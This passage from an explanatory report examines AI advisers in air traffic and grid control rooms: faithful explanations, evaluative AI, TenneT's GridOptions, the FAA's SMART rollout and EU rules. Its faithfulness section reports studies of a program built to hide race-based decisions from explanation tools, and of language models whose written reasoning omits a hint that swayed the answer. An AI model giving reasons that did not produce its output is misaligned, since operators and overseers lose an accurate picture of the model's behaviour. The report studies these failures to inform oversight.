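Most of the favourable evidence from professionals concerns awareness or understanding, while much of the unfavourable evidence from lay people concerns cases where the advice was wrong. The same display could improve a navigator's understanding of what the system plans to do and also make the navigator more willing to follow a bad plan.

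Professionals' preferences don't show whether explanations help operators catch faulty advice either. In ARTIMATION, participants rejected the richer displays for reasons that make sense in a busy sector, but nobody knows how many errors those displays would have revealed. MAHALO came closer to an answer, because some controllers who could see the adviser's target separation used it to correct advice they disagreed with. A better test than any of these studies would give licensed controllers a mix of sound and faulty advice in realistic traffic and vary the displays.

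### Reasons that did not produce the advice

We have assumed so far that an explanation gives the adviser's real reasons. Researchers call such an explanation faithful, and they call an explanation plausible if it gives reasons that a person would find sensible, whether or not they are the real ones. An operator can judge whether an explanation is plausible but usually cannot tell whether it is faithful.

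The TAPAS planning tool shows how an explanation can fail to match the system it explains. A neural network decided which flights to delay, and the flow managers saw a decision tree trained to imitate the network's decisions. Suppose the tree agreed with the network in 95 of 100 decisions. In the other five, it would explain a decision that the network had not made. Even in the 95, the tree might reach the same decision in a different way.

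Methods that rank a system's inputs by importance have a related weakness. Many of them change the inputs slightly and attribute the advice to the inputs whose changes affect the output most. On a power grid, wind speed and wind turbine output rise and fall together. Changing one while leaving the other fixed tests the adviser on situations that rarely occur, such as strong wind with idle turbines. The resulting ranking may describe how the adviser behaves in those situations rather than in the case the engineer is asking about.

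In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a program to fool two widely used explanation methods. It based its decisions on race when it received real records, but used harmless inputs when it recognised the artificial records that the methods create. The explanations pointed to the harmless inputs. Engineers who build control-room advisers have no reason to do this, but the experiment shows that a reasonable list of factors does not prove that the adviser used them.

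Language models can give unfaithful reasons without any such trick. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, so an operator's employer would have to test the model it uses.

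An adviser in a control room could fail in the same way. Suppose a grid engineer tells the model that the supervisor would prefer to reduce a generator's output, and the model recommends doing so partly because of that preference. If its explanation covers only line loads and costs, the engineer would mistake the advice for an independent second opinion.

Fluent explanations also affect people who cannot tell whether the explanations are faithful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident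 in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

A reader can check sources and contradictions, like the path through the maze, without knowing how the model works, and the same is true of many statements about traffic. If the adviser displays a warning that turning flight B would bring it within 4 nautical miles of flight C, the controller can check this on the radar. The warning is a good reason not to turn B even if the software never considered flight C.

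But the explanation would still mislead the controller about the software. A controller who believes that the adviser considered flight C will expect it to consider similar flights next time, and may not look for them. An engineer trying to fix a fault would look in the wrong place. Faithfulness therefore matters more for predicting later recommendations, which requires an accurate mental model of the adviser, than for judging a single one.

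Designers can avoid some of the problem by taking the explanation from the calculation that produced the advice, as Jose and colleagues did in their ship planner. The planner's explanation is incomplete, but the advantage it includes is one the planner actually used. No equally direct method exists for a large neural network, so an operator acting on its advice is safer with facts they can check against other instruments than with an account of how the network reached its decision.

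## Showing several options instead of one recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that software give evidence for and against several actions instead of recommending one, an approach he calls evaluative AI. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool based on a similar idea.

### Why a single recommendation may be the problem

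Miller argues that a recommendation leaves a person little to do except accept or reject it. Adding reasons changes little, because they usually support the recommendation. Even the contrastive explanations in Jose and colleagues' ship planner give only an advantage of the software's choice.

In Miller's view, when software recommends a single option, some people stop considering others, so they follow the recommendation even when it is wrong. Other people dismiss it, and the software gives them no other help.

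Miller bases his alternative on research showing that experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with supporting reasons rarely includes such evidence.

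Miller's paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. He mentions that at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who announces an answer to one who comments on their ideas. This is weak evidence because people at a talk have no decision to make. All 11 experts in Hurter and colleagues' study of conflict advice preferred the plain display with one solution.

### The steps of evaluative AI

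Miller's proposal amounts to a sequence in which the person controls which options receive attention:

1. The software points out what has happened, especially anything unusual, and which data it is using.
2. It filters out unlikely options and may add some that the person has missed.
3. The person picks an option to examine.
4. The software shows the evidence for and against that option, or compares any two options.
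5. The person examines another option or makes the decision.

Miller's own example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects one type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

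Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, built a tool that shows how strongly each finding supports or counts against a hypothesis. It uses a measure called weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the reading from a power line drops to zero, and either the line has disconnected or the meter has failed. The flow on a neighbouring line has risen, which is eight times more likely if the first line has disconnected, so the weight of this finding for disconnection is log₁₀ 8, or +0.9. But the first line's circuit breaker still shows as closed, which is four times more likely if the meter has failed, so the weight of that finding is −0.6. If the two findings are independent, their total is +0.3, so together they double the odds that the line has disconnected. A tool that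 displayed only the total would hide the breaker reading, and that reading is a good reason to telephone the substation.

### Rerouting power by changing the grid's topology

TenneT's tool, GridOptions, helps engineers plan how to relieve congestion. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as an application of evaluative AI.

A grid's topology is how its lines, power stations and consumers are connected. Inside a substation, they connect to heavy conductors called busbars. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars into one when closed and separates them when open.

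Suppose lines 1 and 2 bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation, and lines 3 and 4 carry the power away. With the coupler closed, all 100 megawatts can use either outgoing line. If line 3 opposes the current a third as much as line 4 does, it carries 75 megawatts and line 4 carries 25. If line 3 can safely carry only 70, it is overloaded. An engineer can put lines 1 and 3 on one busbar and lines 2 and 4 on the other, then open the coupler. Line 3 then carries 60 megawatts and line 4 carries 40. (In a real grid, the incoming flows would also change.) The drawback is that if line 4 fails, the power from line 2 can no longer leave through line 3.

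Switching is almost free, whereas the usual remedy, redispatch, means paying power stations to change their output. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) explains that grid operators still make little use of switching because the number of possible topologies grows exponentially with the size of the grid, and calculating their effects takes a long time.

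### The best plan of each kind

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It runs on the evening before the day being planned, when engineers can wait about an hour for results. Each plan specifies the topology for every hour of that day and may have at most three couplers open at once.

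The software first estimates the flows for every topology and hour using DC power flow, a simplified model that ignores losses and voltage differences. It keeps topologies that stay within limits for long stretches. It then generates many random sets of weights for the objectives, such as low line loading and few switching actions. For each set, it builds a plan by finding the best sequence of topologies.

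This produces far too many plans for anyone to read, and the highest-scoring ones may be nearly identical. GridOptions therefore selects plans with a quality-diversity method, which keeps the best plans of each kind instead of the best plans overall. It groups plans by the substations they involve. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few that switch least often. There are usually four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 plans a day.

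Other tools search for several options from the start. ToOp, from the grid companies Elia and 50Hertz, uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites. In a test reported in *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm sorted topologies into 225 cells by how many substations they split (0 to 4) and how much switching they required (0 to 44 steps). It repeatedly altered a topology at random and put the result in the matching cell if that cell was empty or held a worse one. Topologies that split different numbers of substations therefore never replaced each other.

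### Choosing among three plans

GridOptions displays the plans in a table. For each hour, the operator sees the highest line loading with everything in service, the highest loading after the loss of any one element, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The operator can sort and filter the plans, open the detailed flows for an hour, and see the switch positions in each substation. The display also marks equipment that can't be switched remotely.

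In this invented example, leaving every coupler closed would load a line to 124% after an outage:

| Plan | Highest loading, all in service | Highest loading after one outage | Switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 99% | 1 |
| B | 78% | 90% | 5 |
| C | 74% | 106% | 2 |

Plan C has the lowest loading while everything works, but the next outage would overload a line. The operator would probably reject it unless another measure, such as redispatch, could remove that overload. Plan A needs only one action, but flows just over 1% higher than forecast would overload a line after an outage. Plan B could tolerate flows 11% higher. The operator might choose A under steady cloud, when the solar forecast is reliable, but B is safer under broken cloud, unless one of its five switches has been sticking.

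An adviser that recommended one plan would need a rule, set in advance, for weighing switching actions against loading. Suppose it added a penalty for each switching action to the loading after an outage and recommended the plan with the lowest total. With a penalty of 4 points, plans A, B and C score 103, 110 and 114, so it would recommend A. With a penalty of 2, they score 101, 100 and 110, so it would recommend B. The operator would see a firm recommendation, although it depended on a penalty that an engineer chose months earlier without knowing about the clouds or the switch.

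GridOptions only partly follows Miller's proposal. The table shows the disadvantages of every plan, and the operator decides. But Viebahn and colleagues list interactive calculation as a future extension, so operators using the first version could explore only the plans it offered. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) describes the tool's communication as one-way.

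### Lower line loadings, but no measured decisions

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They also found a significant improvement over the plans operators often consider, but give no figure. The comparison with operators' plans is more important because experienced planners already change the topology by hand. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* estimated that the best topologies could reduce the quantity it minimised by 50.7% in one set of results, but that German planners were already achieving about 70% of this reduction. On these figures, better software could add only about 15 percentage points.

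Koster reports that GridOptions was in use in TenneT's control room by October 2025. LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation for the power industry, lists topology optimisation driven by machine learning among TenneT's measures against congestion. The use of machine learning may be a later development, since the first version of GridOptions relied on calculation and search. *Transmission Topology Optimization using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that planners at two European grid operators are also evaluating ToOp.

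These results concern line loadings and computing time. They do not show whether operators choose better from a table of plans than with one recommendation, or how often operators reject a plan that looks good but is unsafe. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying operators' judgement. The researchers showed operators topologies, asked whether they would switch to them and why not if they wouldn't, and turned the answers into rules for the software. This is a good way to stop a tool from offering plans nobody would use, but it doesn't measure the quality of operators' decisions.

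When TenneT first deployed the tool, it checked the same short list of plans against each day's forecast. Generating new plans every day would have meant long waits and could have overloaded operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The team updated the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Using a fixed list loses some of the diversity that the search produces, but it lets operators learn how each plan behaves.

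### When the model of the grid is wrong

Showing several options also gives some protection against errors in the software's model. Suppose 10% of the plans that the simplified model passes would not work. If the operator receives three versions of the same plan, one error probably affects all three, so there is about a 10% chance that none of them works. If the plans are so different that their errors are independent, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In practice, the plans share a forecast and a grid model, so the real chance is somewhere between the two.

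Bannmüller and colleagues tested an algorithm that keeps a diverse set of grid topologies, using 50 congested situations on a standard model grid with 118 connection points. When a simplified model guided the search, the topology it ranked first often increased the cost of redispatch, but the set often included another that reduced it. On a larger test grid, no topology in the set improved on the original one.

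Offering different plans is useful only if someone can then tell which plan is good. Bannmüller and colleagues used a more accurate model to assess the plans. GridOptions also recalculates its selected plans with the full simulation software that operators already use. A German research project, *InnOpTEM*, concluded that operators would still have to examine busbar faults, short-circuit currents and flows into lower-voltage networks before using optimised topologies.

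Optimising for several goals can have a related benefit. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained sets of control programs, each balancing line loading, switching frequency and distance from the normal topology differently. When lines failed, these programs were 30% more successful at preventing a grid failure than a program trained on a single goal. The researchers picked the program from each set that kept the grid running longest, so part of the gain may come from having several to choose from. The test grid had only five connection points, and no operators took part.

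### Pilots who had help before the emergency

Pilots sometimes have to divert to another airport because of a technical failure, a sick passenger or bad weather. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, used this decision to compare recommendations with help that begins earlier. They refined their scenarios with four pilots and then tested 32 other professional pilots in a realistic setting, using four versions of a system:

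- The baseline version showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel, but no AI.
- The recommendation version appeared after an emergency. It ranked the airports and recommended up to three, and pilots could change the criteria.
- Continuous support was available throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but never recommended one.
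- The combined version provided continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, from the proposed airport to reasons for accepting it, and continuous support to let them reason forwards, from the situation to a choice. They predicted that continuous support would reduce over-reliance but take longer, and that combining it with recommendations would be safer and faster.

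Continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system covered, and they accepted it better than recommendations. They also made decisions faster when it was combined with recommendations. But their forward reasoning could be disrupted. Some of their comments suggested that designers should focus on helping pilots gather information quickly.

Zhang and colleagues do not highlight a reduction in over-reliance among their main findings, so the study is better evidence about how pilots reason than about whether they avoid following bad advice. It also doesn't compare showing one option with showing several, because the recommendation version could already propose three airports. The versions differed in when the help arrived and whether the system ranked the options.

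### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a simpler way to keep people thinking. The software withholds its recommendation until the person has given an answer, or until some time has passed. Researchers use the same procedure to measure reliance, but cognitive forcing is meant to change it.

Miller describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance, especially on wrong recommendations. Overall performance did not differ significantly, and participants liked the cognitive forcing versions least. The participants were members of the public doing a general task, so professionals might respond differently.

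Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation and gives the person no help with other options. Zhang and colleagues add that people get no support while working out their own answer, which makes the software less useful. One remedy is to show the relevant facts from the start and hold back only the recommendation.

Operators may have more to gain from answering before they see the advice than the people in these experiments, because it gives them practice in finding solutions. Bainbridge warned that people who only follow advice lose that practice. A grid planner working the evening before has time to answer first, but an air traffic controller with a few minutes to resolve a conflict may not. The controller could instead answer first in training or when traffic is quiet.

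### Showing the limits of safe action

A display can also show which actions are safe without proposing one. The diagram of headings and speeds in the experiments by Westin and colleagues does this.

If flight A turns left by an angle θ and both it and flight B keep flying at 450 knots, their closest distance is |60 sin φ − 63 cos φ| nautical miles, where φ = 45° − θ/2. That distance is less than 5 nautical miles for any heading between about 4 degrees left and 9 degrees right of A's present course. The display would shade headings 087 to 099, and the controller could choose any other heading. Four minutes later, the shaded range would extend from about 7 degrees left to 18 degrees right, so the controller could see that fewer headings remained.

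A display that shades unsafe headings shows them all at once, so controllers can see why their own plan might not work. A controller who prefers a right turn of 15 degrees can see that it is safe at first but not four minutes later. But the unshaded headings are safe only from the hazards included in the calculation, so one of them could still lead into closed airspace.

Experiments have not shown that these displays improve controllers' decisions. The diagram in Westin and colleagues' experiments and the heat map in Hurter and colleagues' study both accompanied a recommendation, so the results don't show how controllers would perform if they saw only the safe limits.

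### Too many options, or the wrong ones

Miller concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort. Grid planners also have limited time. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut report that planners spend about 45 minutes on topology in Germany and aim for under 30 in Belgium. If the software takes 15 minutes, a Belgian planner has at most 15 left. Reviewing 25 plans for one minute each would take 25 minutes, before any additional safety studies.

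Miller replies that filtering can leave a person with less to consider than having no support would. He also cites a 2013 study by Pfaff and colleagues, in which people who could explore their options visually made faster and more accurate decisions. However, filtering gives the software a different kind of influence, because the operator may never think about an option missing from the list.

Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, show how much an incomplete list of options can matter. They studied one congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With every coupler closed, an outage would have overloaded a line in almost every hour, by up to 44%. An exact method found 83 plans, each with a different trade-off between line loading, open couplers, switching and time away from the normal topology.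 Some of these plans changed the topology only once during the day and kept every line within its limit after any single outage.

The researchers also tried an evolutionary search, which improves plans through random changes. In 30 minutes, its best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs, and none of its plans removed the overloads. An operator who saw only those plans could reasonably have concluded that switching would not solve the problem, and paid for redispatch instead.

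The exact method took less than three minutes once the software had calculated the flows for each topology. But it covered only topologies within set limits, used the simplified grid model and assumed that the forecast was correct. Even a complete list of trade-offs therefore depends on what its designers chose to include, and 83 trade-offs are too many to study in one evening.

Designers can set the filter to keep more options, so that it rarely removes a good one. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs pathologists to possible tumours and deliberately flags too many areas, so that a pathologist who finds nothing in them can be fairly confident that the rest of the image is clear. Operators should also be able to enter their own plan and see the evidence for and against it. This would protect against a poor list, provided they have a plan to enter.

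When a decision is due within seconds, operators have little time to compare options. A crew with a TCAS advisory, for instance, has no time to read the case for climbing and the case for descending. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for fairly infrequent decisions with substantial consequences, made by someone who is accountable and has time to explore. Continuous support can move some of that exploration to an earlier, calmer moment, as it did for the pilots choosing an airport. It works less well for a collision warning, because the crew may not have known about the other aircraft a minute earlier.

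## Bringing an AI adviser into service: rules, training and monitoring

On 21 September 2026 the FAA, which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using an AI adviser called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in the airspace around Washington, D.C. Seven weeks later it extended SMART to the whole country. The introduction set off a public dispute about testing, training and accountability. Any organisation that gives its staff an AI adviser has to settle these issues. The European Union has made many of them legal duties, but it has postponed those duties, and they apply to aviation only indirectly.

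### What SMART recommends

SMART helps traffic managers plan the flow of aircraft across a region. It does not resolve conflicts like the one between flights A and B. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the developer Air Space Intelligence, compares it to a chess aid that lets a player see four or five moves ahead. The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends other routes or departure times.

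If a line of storms is expected to limit a corridor to 30 flights an hour when airlines have planned 40, an adviser of this kind might recommend sending six flights around the storms and holding four on the ground until the next hour. Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights that bad weather had cancelled.

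The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a two-page fact sheet, describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that its purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. A bad recommendation should therefore be much more likely to cause a delay than a collision. But a plan that sends too many flights through an understaffed sector still makes controllers' work harder, even if they have never seen the tool.

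### The people who review a recommendation

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how a scheduling recommendation passes through three groups of people. FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

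Second and third reviews may add little protection if the reviewers rely on the first. If each of the three groups independently caught half of the bad recommendations, one in eight would get through. If the second and third groups assumed the first had caught the errors, and each caught only a tenth of what reached them, about 40% would get through. The cockpit study in which a second crew member made no difference to automation bias suggests this is a real danger.

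The chain also separates the people who see the tool's data from those who decide. A local manager may know that a trainee is working the busiest sector, but has to judge a plan that someone else has already selected. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the reasons for a recommendation are passed on with it. They should be, together with the predicted effects on traffic that the flow managers in TAPAS asked for.

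Airlines are a fourth group. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. An airline dispatcher who adopts such a route is also acting on SMART's advice, and may care more about fuel than about a sector's workload.

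### From three airports to the whole country

CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FAA adviser Steve Fulton described a "bounded introduction" of the software, limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Limited operations began in September and involved flights at the three main Washington-area airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to extend the tool slowly, and the FAA planned a 90-day evaluation.

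On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause its AI tool, SMART. They wrote in their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) that they had seen no reports of safety testing and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* also lists questions from the letter, including how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident.

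Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wanted to know whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also feared that the tool might "hallucinate" safety information. Hallucination is best known as a fault of language models, but the FAA describes SMART as a system that predicts traffic, so a wrong forecast is more likely.

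On 10 November, 50 days into the planned 90, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en-route centres. At the December hearing, Bedford explained that aviation companies had asked to test the tool on routes outside the capital region, and that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and centres. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project but named no benchmarks.

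The tool's separation from control systems is a good reason to expect little immediate danger, but it does not show that the recommendations are sound. The early expansion to every en-route centre also made the recommendations harder to evaluate, because it left no centre without the tool for comparison.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide for almost five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the control system. Lawmakers still asked what would replace SMART if it failed. That question will matter more once managers routinely use its forecasts to plan their day.

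### What 180 rerouted flights can show

The FAA's evidence that SMART is beneficial covers only the 50 days since its launch. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in that time, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

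These figures cover only the advice that people followed, so they don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or whether the rejected ones were worse. It is also unclear how the FAA calculated the savings. If it compared each new route with the original flight plan, it credited SMART with reroutes that managers would have ordered anyway. A reroute that produced a saving for one flight may also have delayed another.

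At the December hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The agency could test this by replaying that day, giving SMART only the data available at each moment, and then doing the same for days when a predicted storm never arrived. The test needs both kinds of days because a tool that reroutes traffic around every possible storm would do well when the storm arrived and badly when it didn't.

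### What is public about training and explanations

At the launch, the FAA said it would keep testing the platform and training employees. Its November announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing or training. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that the controllers' union, NATCA, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and therefore could not judge the effect on controllers.

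Controllers need to know that the tool exists, what a SMART reroute looks like in their sector and whom to tell when it causes trouble. The FAA could reply that they don't need training, because their procedures have not changed and traffic managers use the tool. Even if that is right, controllers would be among the first to notice a poor plan. Representative Rick Larsen told the hearing that, if the FAA's account were true, the labour groups should have been saying the same, but they were saying the opposite.

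Several facts that would settle the dispute were still missing from the FAA's published accounts and the press coverage in early December:

- what training the specialists and local managers received, and how long it lasted
- how often the forecasts and recommendations were wrong, especially in bad weather
- what reasons or confidence levels the screen shows
- how many recommendations people changed or rejected at each stage, and why

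The FAA may have this information internally. In a letter of 24 November, lawmakers also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the pace of the rollout, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The agency declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. If the reports are true, other employees who fear retaliation for criticising the tool will stop reporting its mistakes.

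### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern systems classified as high-risk. Three of the Act's articles cover the relationship between a system and the people who use it.

Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to supply instructions and to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may become dangerous, and any changes the provider has planned in advance. If the system can help explain its output, the instructions must also describe how.

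Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article names automation bias and singles out systems that make recommendations. But awareness of the bias may have little effect on its own, since telling people to check more carefully did not help in the experiment on calibrating reliance.

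Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support for it
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and report the matter if it may present a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
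- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The last duty requires an employer to tell a union that a system is coming, but not to involve the union in designing or testing it.

### Which infrastructure the Act covers

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of electricity, gas, water and heating supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The term "safety component" excludes much of what a control room uses. According to the Act's preamble, which gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, these components directly protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An adviser that warns of dangerous overloads probably qualifies as a safety component, but a planning tool that mainly saves redispatch costs might not.

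A provider can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. This argument would be awkward for a company that markets its adviser as a way to improve decisions.

Air traffic and railways are not on this list; the Act instead amends the EU's existing aviation and rail laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 26, which sets out the duties on deployers, is in another part of the Act, so those duties do not carry over in the same way. A European counterpart of SMART would therefore fall mainly under aviation rules.

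The duties for listed uses such as electricity were due to apply from August 2026, but grid operators now have more time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An organisation that buys an adviser in 2026 will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it makes sense to ask for the Article 13 information in the contract.

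### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels:

| Level | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI gathers or analyses information | A tool that predicts conflicts |
| 1B | The AI supports the person's choice of action | A tool that recommends a turn for flight A |
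| 2A | The AI carries out assigned tasks under the person's full oversight | A tool that sends the turn to the aircraft once the controller approves |
| 2B | The person and the AI work towards a shared goal and can negotiate over it | An assistant that discusses alternative plans and takes over some of the work |
| 3 | The AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement | A system that separates aircraft by itself |

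Advisers belong to level 1. The boundary between levels 1A and 1B matches the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. The meta-analysis of automation failures found the largest difference in harm at that boundary.

EASA defines operational explainability as giving users understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. Printing reasons for every advisory is not enough to meet this definition. For flight A, the controller has about four and a half minutes, so an explanation that takes three minutes to read would be too slow, even if it were accurate. An explanation would also be unreliable if it gave a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation.

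In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposal for turning this work into formal specifications. It covers machine-learning systems at levels 1 and 2 and follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to particular fields of aviation in a second proposal. An air traffic control provider could use the first proposal to question a supplier, but would need the second to know exactly what it must demonstrate.

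### Guidance for control systems, power and nuclear plants

Security agencies also advise grid and plant operators. In December 2025 the US cyber agency CISA and its partners in countries including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes.

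The agencies advise organisations to establish whether AI suits the task, to test it before using it on live equipment, and to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose manual skills, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983, and that language models are unsuitable for making safety decisions. They also recommend fallback arrangements. For an AI adviser, this means having planners who can still produce a workable plan without it.

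Energy regulators have been less specific. In 2025 the British regulator Ofgem issued *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, which sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff competence but creates no new obligations. In joint considerations published in 2024, nuclear regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States tied the scrutiny a system needs to the consequences of its failure and to how much it does by itself.

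Together, these texts imply four tasks for managers: teaching staff the adviser's limits, practising how to respond when it fails, recording what staff do with its advice, and telling them when an update changes the adviser. None of the texts gives managers practical instructions.

### Teaching the limits and rehearsing the failures

A list of limits is useful only if operators can recognise when they apply. "Performance may vary in adverse weather" is too vague for a planner to act on. A more useful warning would be "when storms cover more than a third of the sector, four recommendations in ten have been wrong, so compare the plan with the latest radar image". To write such a warning, the supplier has to measure error rates by situation, and the buyer has to ask for those figures.

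Experience on the job alone won't teach people about rare failures. Suppose a planner receives 20 recommendations a shift, works 180 shifts a year, and one recommendation in 10,000 contains a serious error. The planner will meet such an error about once every 2.8 years. A simulator session with four planted errors would expose the planner to as many errors of this kind as about 11 years of work.

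Instructors should mix the errors into ordinary exercises. Planners who know that a session is about bad advice will look for it, so their results will be a poor guide to how they perform on a normal shift. Some exercises should copy the FirstEnergy failure, with a tool that stops working without any sign. Others should include a sensible-looking plan based on weather data that is two hours old. Planners should also work some sessions without the tool to prepare for outages.

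People outside the control room need a smaller version of this training. For SMART, they would include the controllers who receive the rerouted traffic and the specialists in Washington who choose what to forward.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

The simplest record of an adviser's use is the share of its recommendations that people accept. This figure is easy to collect, but a high one is not proof of success, though managers may be tempted to treat it that way. The operator who overrode the adviser in storms and the one who overrode it at random both accepted 80% of its recommendations, but only the first knew where the adviser failed.

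The rate becomes informative only in combination with the adviser's accuracy. Let a be the share of advice that people accept and p the share that is good. If a is greater than p, they must have accepted some bad advice, and the smallest possible share of the bad advice that they accepted is

(a − p) / (1 − p)

If operators in the storm example accept 90% of the advice in ordinary weather, when 97.5% of it is right, the 10% they reject may include every error. If they also accept 90 of every 100 recommendations in storms, when only 60 are good, they accept at least 30 of the 40 bad ones, or 75%. An acceptance rate that stays the same when the adviser gets worse is a warning sign, but an annual average would hide it.

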